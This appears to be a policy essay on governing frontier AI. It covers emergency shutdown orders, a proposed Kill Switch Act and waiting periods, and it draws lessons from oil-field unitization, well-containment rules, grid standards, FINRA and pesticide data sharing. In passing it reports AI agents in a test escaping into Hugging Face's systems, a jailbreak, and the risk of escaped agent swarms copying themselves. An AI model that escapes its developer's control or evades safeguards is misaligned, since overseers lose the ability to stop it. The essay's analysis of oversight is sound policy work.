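On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order to let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, but he did not mention access to Fable 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* adds that he reserved the right to change the requirements again. The order applied only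 to Anthropic, but other developers could see that they might face similar restrictions. Also on 26 June, another developer said that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, and it said it would restore access the next day.

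The episode is good evidence that the government can quickly stop an American developer's hosted model. Anthropic complied at once although it thought the order was mistaken, and it was still in business when the order ended. But export control was a poor fit for dealing with a dangerous model, because export law mainly governs who receives a technology. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept access to Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost it. The order also did not limit Anthropic's further training of the models or give the company a published standard to meet.

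The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the jailbreak either. Researchers reportedly discovered it, so the discovery may count as structured testing, and Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. The bill could therefore exclude both of the most prominent uses or failures of control in the summer of 2026.

Another borrowed power is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on it to require developers to report their safety tests. In February 2026, Trump administration defence officials threatened to use it to force Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military uses of Claude, according to a public statement by Amodei. Officials can therefore use the Act to weaken safeguards as well as to strengthen them.

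### Whether officials have the skill and speed

Critics often object that officials don't understand the technology well enough to use emergency powers and will act too slowly. The June episode supports the first concern more than the second. If Anthropic's account is right, officials shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users over an ability that competing products already had. The company warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases.

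However, developers also make bad decisions about their own systems. OpenAI's staff had far better information than any official when they decided to let the test continue in June. Lifland expects judgements to be disputed under any procedure because the science of risk assessment is immature, but still prefers a government veto to trusting companies to weigh public harm against their own profits.

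Lawmakers could narrow the knowledge gap by giving officials expert staff and regular access to the models before an emergency. The Kill Switch Act gives the job to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends networks, but authorises no extra money or staff. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help more, because they would already know a company's systems when something went wrong. Zvi doubts that tests and audits alone will bind a reluctant company. His *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* observes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate one for its own use.

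In the fastest incidents, even a skilled official will be too late, because a swarm of agents can do a great deal of damage in the hours it takes to draft an order and consult two other departments. For these incidents, the most useful part of the Kill Switch Act may be the duty to maintain a working shutdown mechanism. That duty would be more useful if companies also had to decide in advance which alarms would stop a system automatically. Officials could then reserve emergency orders for cases in which a company refused to act or restarted the system too soon.

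### Favouring large firms, or punishing disfavoured ones

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei in August of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, known for their long queues. Such critics fear that complicated rules will protect the companies that can afford to comply. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the largest companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training cost.

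The Kill Switch Act largely meets this objection, since it exempts any company that earns less than $500 million from its models. An emergency power also places little burden on a company until an official uses it, unlike a licence that every newcomer must obtain. But the exemption would cover a start-up that trained an extremely dangerous model before earning anything. A test based on a model's capabilities would be better at catching such a company, although officials would have to measure those capabilities.

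Amodei's proposal is more vulnerable to the objection, because a government that can block a release can also decide who gets access first. When Lutnick partly lifted the June order, only organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5. That priority was reasonable for defence against hacking, but it also meant that officials were choosing which businesses could use one of the best tools available.

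The danger of political abuse is more serious. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected a link to the Department of War's February decision to designate the company a supply chain risk. This does not prove that the June order was a punishment, and the government lifted it after Anthropic changed its safeguards. But the order's secrecy made the suspicion impossible to dispel. Just Security also thinks that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have been able to act only through private orders to single companies.

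That observation makes the fear of abuse a reason to pass a statute. If a government will improvise in an emergency anyway, it is better for Congress to write down when the government may act and how a company can object. Anthropic took this position on the evening it received the order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

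The Kill Switch Act only partly provides such a process. The Secretary must explain an order to Congress, but need not publish the reasons or show a judge any evidence beforehand. Three changes would make abuse harder without delaying the first response: an order could lapse after perhaps 14 days unless a court extended it, the company could receive the evidence with the order, and the Secretary could publish a summary once the immediate danger had passed. They would not help if an official refused to use the power when it was needed, because a law cannot easily make someone recognise an emergency.

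### Foreign developers and published weights

An emergency order works best against a company that runs its model on its own computers and has employees and assets within the government's reach. Anthropic met both conditions in June, which is why its models went offline the same evening. Other developers might not meet either condition.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can take down the files, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. The Kill Switch Act may not even apply to a developer that only publishes weights, because it covers companies that offer a system through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". The department must consider how developers release their weights when it revises the definitions, so it could try to include these developers. That would let it order other companies to stop hosting a dangerous model, if they met the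 revenue test themselves, but would not affect people running private copies. The useful time to intervene with open-weight models is before publication, and of the American proposals, Amodei's proposed power to block a release does this most directly.

Emergency powers are also hard to enforce against foreign developers. The Kill Switch Act lets officials investigate abroad only as far as applicable law allows, and a Chinese company with no American assets could ignore both the order and the fine. The European Commission has more leverage over foreign companies that want to sell in the EU's large market, but a company can leave that market and continue developing the model elsewhere. Export controls restrict foreigners' use of American technology, but they do not stop Americans from using a foreign model.

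Substitutes also reduce the benefit of an order that works. Suppose that criminals are using a model to attack hospitals, the government shuts it down, and 80% of the criminals switch to a foreign or open-weight model that is just as good. The order then averts at most a fifth of the harm, while every honest user loses access to the model. Anthropic's complaint about GPT-5.5 was essentially this. An order averts more of the harm if the model is far better than its rivals or if the danger comes from the system itself. For example, if a swarm of agents escapes its developer's control, shutting it down ends the threat from that swarm even if other models are available, provided it has not copied itself elsewhere.

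### How much time a domestic slowdown buys

Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow the whole process by which AI helps to build better AI, so its value depends on how much time it would gain. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has estimated this with a forecasting model, assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous.

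| Measure | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are the middle of very wide ranges, and they depend on assumptions about a process that nobody has observed from start to finish. They are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

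Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the level of capability he fears. Even if every wait added its full length to the schedule, six of them would add 84 days. On the same assumption, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, far more than Lifland's estimate, presumably because companies would keep making progress with their older models while they waited.

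Lifland believes making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks a domestic rule cannot provide enough time and the two countries need an agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed, he would resume at the slowest pace that still kept the United States ahead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further. They have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

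Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He would protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad, and use part of that lead to develop AI more slowly at home. Congress may soon restrict chip exports. In November, House leaders from both parties supported adding such restrictions to the annual defence bill.

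The disagreement is mostly about how much safety work remains. If companies need another few months to learn how to control the next generation of models, a wait of 60 to 90 days per model could give them much of that time, and the American lead might be long enough to allow it, but the wait would make little difference if they need ten years. Nobody can currently show which estimate is closer to the truth, and Lifland himself supports the waiting period as a first step.

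This objection is much weaker against emergency orders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an American company's systems, so an order to stop that test would not have required China's agreement.

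## Compelled collective action

An emergency order stops one firm while its rivals continue. Some hazards of frontier AI, such as developers using each new model to build the next, shrink only if every developer takes the same precaution. Laws that compel collective action bind even the owners who object, but they differ in what they require.

| What the law compels | Example | Who sets the terms | What happens to an objector |
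|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | American stockbrokers must join an industry body | The body's board, under a federal agency | It can appeal a penalty, but it must leave the business if it will not join |
| Money | Owners in a landslide district pay for pumps | An elected board, after public hearings | It owes the assessment, which becomes a lien on its land |
| Conduct | Power companies follow reliability standards | The industry drafts them and a federal agency approves them | It can vote against a standard, but pays a fine for breaking it |
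| A shared capability | Oil companies must have access to equipment that can cap a deep-water well | A regulator sets the requirement and companies decide how to meet it | It gets no permit to drill |

A company needs more trust to join a compulsory body than to meet a requirement to have a particular capability. With a capability, it knows what it has to provide and can compare suppliers, but as a member it must obey rules that the body has not yet written.

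### Binding the minority in an oil field

Voluntary talks over oil fields often failed because owners could not agree on what their leases were worth. By 1985 every oil and gas state except Texas had passed a law requiring owners to cooperate, according to Weaver.

In Oklahoma, a state commission issues an order that creates the unit and sets out a plan for running it. Under the Oklahoma Statutes' *Ratification or approval of plan by lessees and owners* (2022), the order takes effect only if the plan is approved both by companies holding the drilling leases on at least 63% of the area and by owners of at least 63% of the standard royalty, the share of output that goes to the holders of the mineral rights. If either approval is still missing after six months, the order lapses. Votes are weighted by the size of each holding, so a company with leases on more than 37% of the area can block a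 plan that dozens of smaller companies want.

The Oklahoma Statutes' *Order* (2019) section bases each tract's share of the output on its value relative to the others, with no fixed formula. Relevant factors include acreage, recoverable oil, position on the reservoir, and what the tract would probably have produced without the unit. The leaseholders elect the operator. If a leaseholder can't pay its costs promptly, the others cover them, but it owes interest and a penalty. For example, if it pays none of its $500,000 share of a drilling bill, the unit can charge it three times that amount, $1.5 million, presumably because the others have risked their money on wells that may turn out dry.

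Small producers fought this law. Libecap and Wiggins recount that bills failed in 1941 and 1943, and that the 1945 act passed only with large concessions. It required 85% approval, exempted older fields, and allowed units only on land where drilling had already found oil. Opponents tried to repeal it in 1947. By 1951, however, one field was producing 70,000 barrels a day more than it would have without its unit, and the legislature cut the approval threshold to 63% with little controversy. Opponents of an AI scheme would be harder to win over this way, because its main benefit would be preventing a disaster, which is less visible than extra oil production.

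Oklahoma still limits compelled agreements to proven land, so it can force companies to agree only after they have learned which leases are rich, when they disagree most over shares.

In Texas, by contrast, an agreement under the Natural Resources Code's *Cooperative Development* chapter binds only the people who sign it, and the state must find that it protects the rights of those who do not.

In *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization Legislation*, MacDonald compared Oklahoma and Texas using field lists from 1999, decades after the period that Libecap and Wiggins studied. Among the largest fields, 91% had units in Oklahoma and 46% in Texas. In random samples of all fields, the figures were 25% and 4%. But a single operator controlled every lease in 65% of the sampled Texas fields and 18% of the Oklahoma ones, and such fields hardly need units. If all the units were in the remaining fields,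 the rates there would be about 31% in Oklahoma and 12% in Texas, so Oklahoma's rate would be less than three times that of Texas instead of about six times.

Texas owners also gained some of the benefits without complete units. In 85% of large Texas fields and all large Oklahoma fields, operators were injecting water or gas, or otherwise maintaining pressure, to recover more oil. Compulsion therefore probably did more to spread units and save the cost of surplus wells than to increase oil recovery.

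MacDonald suggests that Oklahoma accepted a stronger law because its fields had more owners. If so, the states already differed before the law, which makes its effect harder to isolate. But more owners should also have made voluntary agreement harder, so Oklahoma probably would not have reached 91% without compulsion.

### Capping a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. Oil poured from BP's Macondo well for 87 days while engineers improvised ways to cap it 5,000 feet under water. On 21 July, six days after a cap stopped the flow, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would build a system to contain any future blowout and committed $1 billion to it, according to EHS Journal's *Deepwater Drilling* (2011).

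Oil companies set up the non-profit Marine Well Containment Company to own and operate a system for containing deepwater well blowouts. In *Testimony on "Gulf of Mexico"*, its chief executive, Massey (2011), told Congress that an interim system had been ready since February 2011. Its main component was a capping stack, a heavy assembly of valves that can shut off a well or divert the oil to ships above. The system could handle 60,000 barrels of fluid a day at depths of up to 8,000 feet, and the company planned to extend this to 100,000 barrels and 10,000 feet.

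The government never ordered these rivals to work together. It suspended deep-water drilling in May 2010, and in November, after lifting the suspension, it told companies to show that they could contain a blowout before they applied to drill. The four founders had committed themselves months earlier, while their deep-water drilling was stopped. They probably expected a requirement like this, and they had a strong interest in resuming drilling.

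The requirement is now permanent. BSEE, the federal offshore safety regulator, says anyone drilling a subsea well in the Gulf must show that they have access to a capping stack and to the people and ships needed to install it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the source control, containment, and collocated equipment requirements?* requires companies to keep containment equipment available for inspection at all times.

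This design deals with both free-riders and hold-outs. A company that doesn't pay for access cannot drill. It also can't block the system, because the founders could build it without that company. In an oil field, by contrast, the best plan may need wells on the hold-out's lease. By April 2011 the containment company had ten members, which had drilled about 70% of the Gulf's recent deep-water wells. Others could buy access one well at a time, at fees that Guillory (2010) said would depend on their drilling activity. A second consortium serves the Gulf, so an operator that dislikes one provider's terms can try the other.

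Cooperation was easier because companies had to reveal few secrets. A company can help pay for a capping stack without telling competitors where it expects to find oil. The system also doesn't change how each company drills, so it may limit the next spill without making a blowout less likely.

### Standards for the power grid

Power companies on a connected grid can black out one another's customers. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States in 1965, utilities formed what became the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) to write common operating standards, but compliance was voluntary.

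On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had not cut back far enough. The alarm software in its control room had failed, and its operators did not understand what was happening. The outage spread through eight states and Ontario, cutting power to about 50 million people. American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's standards, and their first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory.

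In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards for the whole electricity industry. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 2006, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

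Industry experts draft each standard. Power companies, large customers and other groups then vote on it in separate segments, so the most numerous group can't outvote the rest. Approval takes a two-thirds majority weighted by segment. NERC's independent trustees must also adopt the standard. FERC can approve it or send it back, and can order NERC to deal with a neglected problem, but can't write the standard itself. A company that voted against the standard must still comply, and it can appeal any penalty to FERC and then to the courts.

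Mandatory standards work only for problems that the industry or FERC chooses to tackle. In February 2011 a freeze disabled power plants in Texas, and investigators recommended that plant owners prepare for cold weather. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. Ten years later a worse storm cut power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and over 200 people died. Mandatory cold-weather standards did not take effect until 2023. The companies that would have had to pay for insulation could vote on whether to require it, although FERC could have pressed NERC much sooner.

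### A compulsory body for AI developers

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI, modelled on American financial regulation. Stockbrokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which covers more than 3,000 firms and is funded by industry fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects members, and can fine them or bar them for life. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves the rules and hears appeals.

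Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a new agency and require every AI company above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join a self-regulatory body. That body would be the Frontier Model Forum, the association that most leading developers already belong to. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. Members would pay for the body and lend it technical staff, and it could offer higher salaries than a government office can.

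If a new model scored above a set threshold on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were poor, the developer would have to reduce the risk or withhold the model. If the developer released it anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer. The agency could sue if the body did nothing.

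Minor changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, though the agency could suspend them later. Larger changes would need public comment and the agency's approval, a process Thomas expects to take months rather than years. If the members want the rules to keep up with the technology, these procedures should help.

In the four-firm example, a compulsory body could secure any joint delay that cost each firm less than 8, since no firm would need to fear that a rival would ignore the delay. The supervising agency matters most when the cost is between 8 and 28, because every member would then vote against a delay that the public wanted. Thomas gives the agency the final say over the rules, but the agency would have to be willing to impose a rule that the whole industry opposed.

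The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. Thomas expects the AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with a board seat, so it would need at least 13 independent directors for the same majority. The proposal doesn't specify how many independent directors the body would have.

### Overseers that firms may choose

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes an incentive instead of compulsion. A government commission would license private bodies, which would write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer could choose a body to join or stay out. If it joined and met the standards, victims could not sue it for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct.

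Developers might all choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball proposes a collective penalty. If a body proves negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer under it loses protection. A careful company would then have reason to avoid a body that tolerated careless ones. The threat is less credible if most of the industry uses one body, because the commission would hesitate to expose all those companies to lawsuits for one company's failure.

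In the four-firm example, a firm loses 1 by delaying, so it would delay in return for a liability shield it valued at more than 1. The shield's value depends on the hazard. Ball's shield would leave companies liable for what their own models do in internal use, so it would not protect OpenAI after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Thomas adds that developers discount liability for a catastrophe because it would bankrupt them anyway. Such a developer has little reason to delay in exchange for protection from those claims.

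California's SB 813 resembles Ball's plan. As Thomas described it in April 2026, when it was still a bill, a state commission would license private verifiers, and developers they approved would receive liability benefits. Thomas objects that a voluntary scheme cannot stop developers that stay out from undercutting those that join.

### What a common response team would need

Neither Thomas nor Ball proposes an AI counterpart to the Marine Well Containment Company. As an illustration, a law could require developers to have access to a team that could help contain escaped agents before they run powerful ones. The team would trace escaped agents across companies' computers, get hosting companies to suspend the accounts and passwords the agents are using, and warn other possible victims.

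Such a team would need legal authority, or contracts signed in advance, to act on computers that no developer owns. In July, for example, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems as well as OpenAI's. The team would also need common formats for activity logs and regular drills, because agents can spread in hours. Many oil wells can use the same capping stack, but AI developers build their systems differently, so engineers would have to agree on ways to connect to them. Developers would then have to show outsiders more than an oil company does when it shares a valve.

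Money looks like a smaller obstacle than enforcement. The four oil companies' $1 billion equals what Anthropic is reportedly paying Accenture over five years. The Gulf rule worked through drilling permits, but American developers don't need a permit to train or test a model, so Congress would have to create an equivalent approval or rely on fines. Even a well-funded team could do little about published weights that strangers were running on their own machines.

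### The argument for majority rule

The case for binding hold-outs has five premises:

1. Joint action would be worth more to the owners, taken together, than it would cost them.
2. If all owners must agree, any one of them can block the scheme, and some will do so to get better terms or because they distrust the figures.
3. Many worthwhile schemes will then fail or come too late.
4. If a large majority can bind the rest, a small owner gains little by refusing.
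5. The terms can leave the outvoted owners at least as well off as they would have been without the scheme.

If all five premises hold, a law that binds the minority benefits some owners and harms none. Texas is good evidence for the second and third. The first is uncertain for AI, since nobody knows which developers would gain from a joint slowdown.

The fifth premise is the most doubtful. Smith and Libecap argue that in fields containing both oil and gas, there may be no unit plan that every owner prefers to their other options, in which case compulsion harms at least one of them. The four-firm example can show a milder problem. Suppose delay costs three firms 3 each and the fourth firm 10. Compared with no delay, a joint delay leaves each of the first three better off by 5 and the fourth worse off by 2. The others could compensate the fourth out of their combined gain of 15, but every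 firm would then have reason to exaggerate its costs. Majority rule at least stops such claims from blocking the scheme, so only the size of the payment remains in dispute.

If the fifth premise fails, the public's interest can make up for it. A hold-out in an oil field mainly wastes its neighbours' oil, while a careless AI developer endangers people who own no part of the industry. A government can forbid such carelessness without showing that the developer will gain. But this doesn't justify letting a majority of developers write the rules, since most of the people at risk would have no vote.

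James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that a higher voting threshold better protects people from harmful decisions but makes agreement harder to reach. In a body of 12 developers with one vote each, a 63% rule would require eight votes, so five members could block a proposal. Oklahoma's original 85% rule would require 11 votes, so two members could block it. If votes were weighted by computing power, as they are by area in an oil field, one or two of the largest companies might have a veto.

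### Newcomers, private power and careless majorities

Established companies could write rules that hurt newcomers. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so compliance adds little to the cost, and that newcomers could object during public comment. DeepSeek's cheap final training run suggests that some future competitors may spend much less. A rule can also exclude a rival without costing much. For example, developers that keep their weights private could vote to require every developer to monitor how people use its models, which developers that publish their weights often cannot do. Members with money at stake are poor judges of whether such a rule is a sensible safety measure or a way to remove a competitor.

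The grid law has a useful safeguard for competition. FERC must give weight to NERC's technical expertise but may not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. A law can also limit the scope of cooperation. Texas lets owners run an oil field together but bars their unit agreement from covering joint refining or marketing.

Another objection is that private bodies should not wield public power. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a version of this objection when it upheld the 1945 unitization act. Federal courts have been stricter. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a coal law under which the industry proposed prices and a federal agency could approve or change them. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC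 had reviewed the decision. Thomas's supervising agency is meant to provide the government oversight these rulings require. This would probably cause some delay, since the agency might have to review an order to withdraw a model before the order took effect.

A careless majority could also bind a careful minority. This is hard to avoid in an oil field, because a reservoir can have only one plan. AI rules can set a minimum and let each developer exceed it, so a cautious company need not lower its own standards. It would still suffer if the minimum were too low, because a thief can steal weights from the worst-guarded company, and legislators might treat the industry's weak standard as a reason not to act. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the agency raise the minimum on its own authority, a power FERC lacked when NERC chose guidance over cold-weather standards.

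## Making competitors share proprietary technology and data

Oil companies could share a capping stack without telling one another where they expected to find oil. AI developers would find it harder to keep their secrets out of joint safety work, because a developer can't check for a fault that a rival has found without knowing what the fault is, or copy a rival's safeguard without knowing how it works.

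The table ranks what developers might share, from the best bargain to the worst.

| What a developer would share | Cost to the developer | Safety it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Low. They embarrass the company and may invite lawsuits, but give rivals little to copy. | High if they arrive early, because others can look for the same fault. |
| Results of safety tests | Low to moderate. They hint at what the next model can do. | High for an agency that can compare models, lower for a rival. |
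| Safety methods | Low if the method only adds safety, high if it also makes models more capable. | High, because every rival can use them. |
| Access to an unreleased model | Moderate if a trusted tester gets it, high if a rival does and trains its own model on the answers. | High for a tester, low for a rival. |
| Weights | Very high. They are most of the product. | Usually negative, because each copy is another one to steal. |

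Nobody has measured either column, so the ranking is a judgement, and the details of what is shared can change it. For example, an incident report that explains exactly how agents escaped a test could help an attacker as much as it helps a rival's safety team.

### Paying for a rival's safety data

American pesticide law requires companies to let competitors rely on their safety tests, and requires the competitors to pay for this. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it and support its application with test data. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court noted that the chemical company Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data. If every later maker of the same chemical had to repeat the tests, the public would learn little and the first company would face less competition.

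The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* sets out a compromise. For ten years after the EPA first registers a new active ingredient, a later applicant generally needs the original company's written permission to rely on its data. From then until 15 years after the company submitted the data, the applicant can cite them if it offers to pay. If the companies haven't agreed on a price or a way to set one within 90 days, either can demand binding arbitration. After both periods, anyone can cite the data for free. The applicant never needs to see the data, because the EPA already has a copy.

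An original company that refuses to negotiate or arbitrate loses its right to payment, and an applicant that refuses loses its registration. The EPA may not hold up a registration while the companies dispute the price, so the original company can't use the dispute to keep a competitor out. A court can review the arbitrator's decision only for fraud or other misconduct. According to ELR's case summary *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002), a federal court has confirmed that the winner can enforce an award.

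The statute gives arbitrators no formula for pricing the data. Splitting Monsanto's $23.6 million cost equally among four companies would come to $5.9 million each. But a company that cites the data to enter a large market years early may gain far more than that, and Monsanto may lose far more. Cost is easier to prove than lost profit, which the original company has an incentive to exaggerate.

FIFRA also helps companies cooperate on new tests. If the EPA needs more data on a pesticide already on sale, every company that has registered the pesticide must show within 90 days that it is arranging to provide the data. Several companies can share the cost of one study, and each that pays can examine the results. If they haven't settled the terms 60 days after telling the EPA of their plan, any of them can demand arbitration. The EPA can suspend the registration of a company that doesn't cooperate.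 Congress could use the same procedure for tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons. These tests are expensive to design, but a developer could help pay for them without revealing how it builds its models.

### A drug-safety programme that rivals couldn't agree on

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows some dangerous drugs on the market only with a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme that may, for instance, restrict which pharmacies supply the drug. Until December 2019, the law generally required the brand-name company and makers of generic copies to run the strictest of these measures as a single shared system, so the brand-name company had to negotiate with firms that were about to compete for its customers.

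The talks over a shared safety programme for Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug sold by Jazz Pharmaceuticals, went badly. The drug's active ingredient is a form of GHB, a sedative that people abuse. The generic maker Roxane first approached Jazz in October 2012, according to the FDA memorandum *Decision to waive the requirement for a single, shared system REMS* (Sharp, 2017). Three years later, the companies still disagreed about voting. The generic makers wanted one vote per company, which would have let them outvote Jazz. Jazz wanted decisions made by consensus until the programme was running, which would have given it a veto.

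A confidentiality agreement made the deadlock worse. The generic makers had signed it, and it barred them from using anything they learned in the talks to build a separate programme. They would not bring in their operations staff until the legal terms were settled, because if the talks failed, those staff could not work on a separate programme. Jazz accused them of stalling.

Jazz also changed its position on what safety required. In 2009 it asked the FDA to let several pharmacies supply Xyrem, arguing that the limit of one pharmacy made access harder for patients. By the time it dropped the request in early 2011, it had listed patents on parts of the safety programme. In 2013 it told investors that changes to the programme might weaken its patents' protection against generic competitors, and in 2014 it argued that dropping the limit would put patients at risk. Jazz may have had sincere safety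 concerns, but its argument also served its commercial interests. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty judging a developer's claim that only its own safeguard works.

Sharp wrote that the FDA had no effective way to make the companies agree. In January 2017, more than four years after Roxane's first approach, the FDA waived the requirement and accepted a separate programme that the generic makers had jointly proposed. The generic makers also compete with one another, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the deadlock, but Jazz, unlike them, stood to gain from delay.

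The generic programme limits how much information the two sides must exchange. Before supplying a patient, a pharmacy uses an electronic switch to check the programme's own databases. It then asks the Xyrem pharmacy whether the patient has an overlapping prescription, and whether the Xyrem programme has removed the patient or the doctor for suspected abuse. The pharmacy doesn't see the rest of Xyrem's records. AI developers could similarly ask one another whether a customer had lost an account for trying to build a weapon, without exchanging customer lists.

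By May 2019, the FDA had waived the shared system for four drugs (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Explains Why it Waived a Shared REMS for Letairis Generics*). In the latest case, Gilead had rejected the generic makers' proposal to admit every pharmacy that met the programme's standards, and had suggested that they apply for a waiver. In an earlier case, the FDA reasoned that a waiver removes the brand-name company's "economic incentive not to agree" (FDA Law Blog, *In a Parallel Universe*). With a waiver, generics can enter the market even if the brand-name company refuses to cooperate.

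Congress changed the law in December 2019. Under the current U.S. Code, a generic maker can join a shared system or use different methods that achieve the same level of safety. The FDA can require a shared system only if no separate system would be good enough. The cost of the old rule is hard to estimate. The Congressional Research Service (2017) reports an estimate that misuse of REMS and other restricted distribution cost the United States $5.4 billion a year, but the generic drug industry sponsored the study behind the estimate, which covers more than failed talks over shared systems.

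FIFRA avoids this kind of deadlock by letting a later company enter the market first and settle payment afterwards. A law that made AI developers share safety methods should do the same, or the owner of a method could block its use by negotiating slowly.

### Pooling aircraft patents

In 1917 patents held American aircraft makers back more than a lack of knowledge did. Wright-Martin owned the Wright brothers' patent on controlling an aeroplane in flight, and Curtiss owned other important patents. Other manufacturers faced lawsuits or high royalties just as the country was entering the First World War. In March Congress set aside $1 million so that the army and navy could buy or condemn the main patents, and a government advisory committee pressed the companies to reach a deal.

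In July they formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association. Members could use one another's patents for a royalty of $200 per aircraft, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association. Because the royalty was charged on each aircraft, nobody had to guess how many aircraft the patents would help to sell. The pool closed in 1975 under an antitrust settlement.

Historians disagree about whether the patents had held back production. Ron Katznelson and John Howells argued in 2015 that they had not, and that the government used its power as the main buyer to get the patents cheaply. If they are right, the pool is better evidence that a government can force patent owners to accept a low price than that it can rescue a blocked industry.

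The pool is also an imperfect model for AI because patents are public. Anybody could read how the Wrights controlled an aeroplane, and members of the pool bought only the right to use the idea. AI developers keep many of their best methods secret, so a compulsory licence would have to make the owner teach its competitors. An unwilling owner could leave out details needed to make a method work, and competitors would still know the secret after the licence ended.

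### Repairing the same airbag in rival cars

Takata made airbag inflators, the parts that fill an airbag with gas in a crash. Some burst and threw hot metal into the car. By the end of October 2015, officials had confirmed 99 incidents in the United States that had allegedly caused death or injury, and seven drivers had died. Twelve vehicle manufacturers had recalled about 23 million inflators, and Takata could not replace them fast enough. At its expected rate of about 850,000 a month, Takata would have needed at least 27 months, even if it had sent every replacement to the United States.

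In *Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A; Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* (2015), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, describes how it coordinated the repairs. The agency asked Takata and six other suppliers how many inflators they could make, how reliable these were, and what they had already promised to customers. It asked carmakers how many inflators they needed and when they expected to get them. It then brought the carmakers together to examine combined data and agree on how to judge which cars were most dangerous.

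The main risk factors were an inflator's age, its exposure to heat and humidity, and its position in the car. Each manufacturer used these factors to sort its vehicles into groups, and NHTSA made the lists binding. Manufacturers had to have enough parts for the most dangerous group by 31 March 2016, for the second group by the end of September, and for the third by the end of December. Takata paid for an independent monitor to check progress.

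The order didn't require any supplier to share its designs with another. Three competitors already made inflators that they could adapt to fit Takata's airbags, and by October 2015 they were due to supply about 70% of the inflators in Takata's replacement kits. The manufacturers bought these parts through ordinary contracts, and the order stated that antitrust law still applied. NHTSA mostly needed information about supply and risk, which revealed much less than the designs would have.

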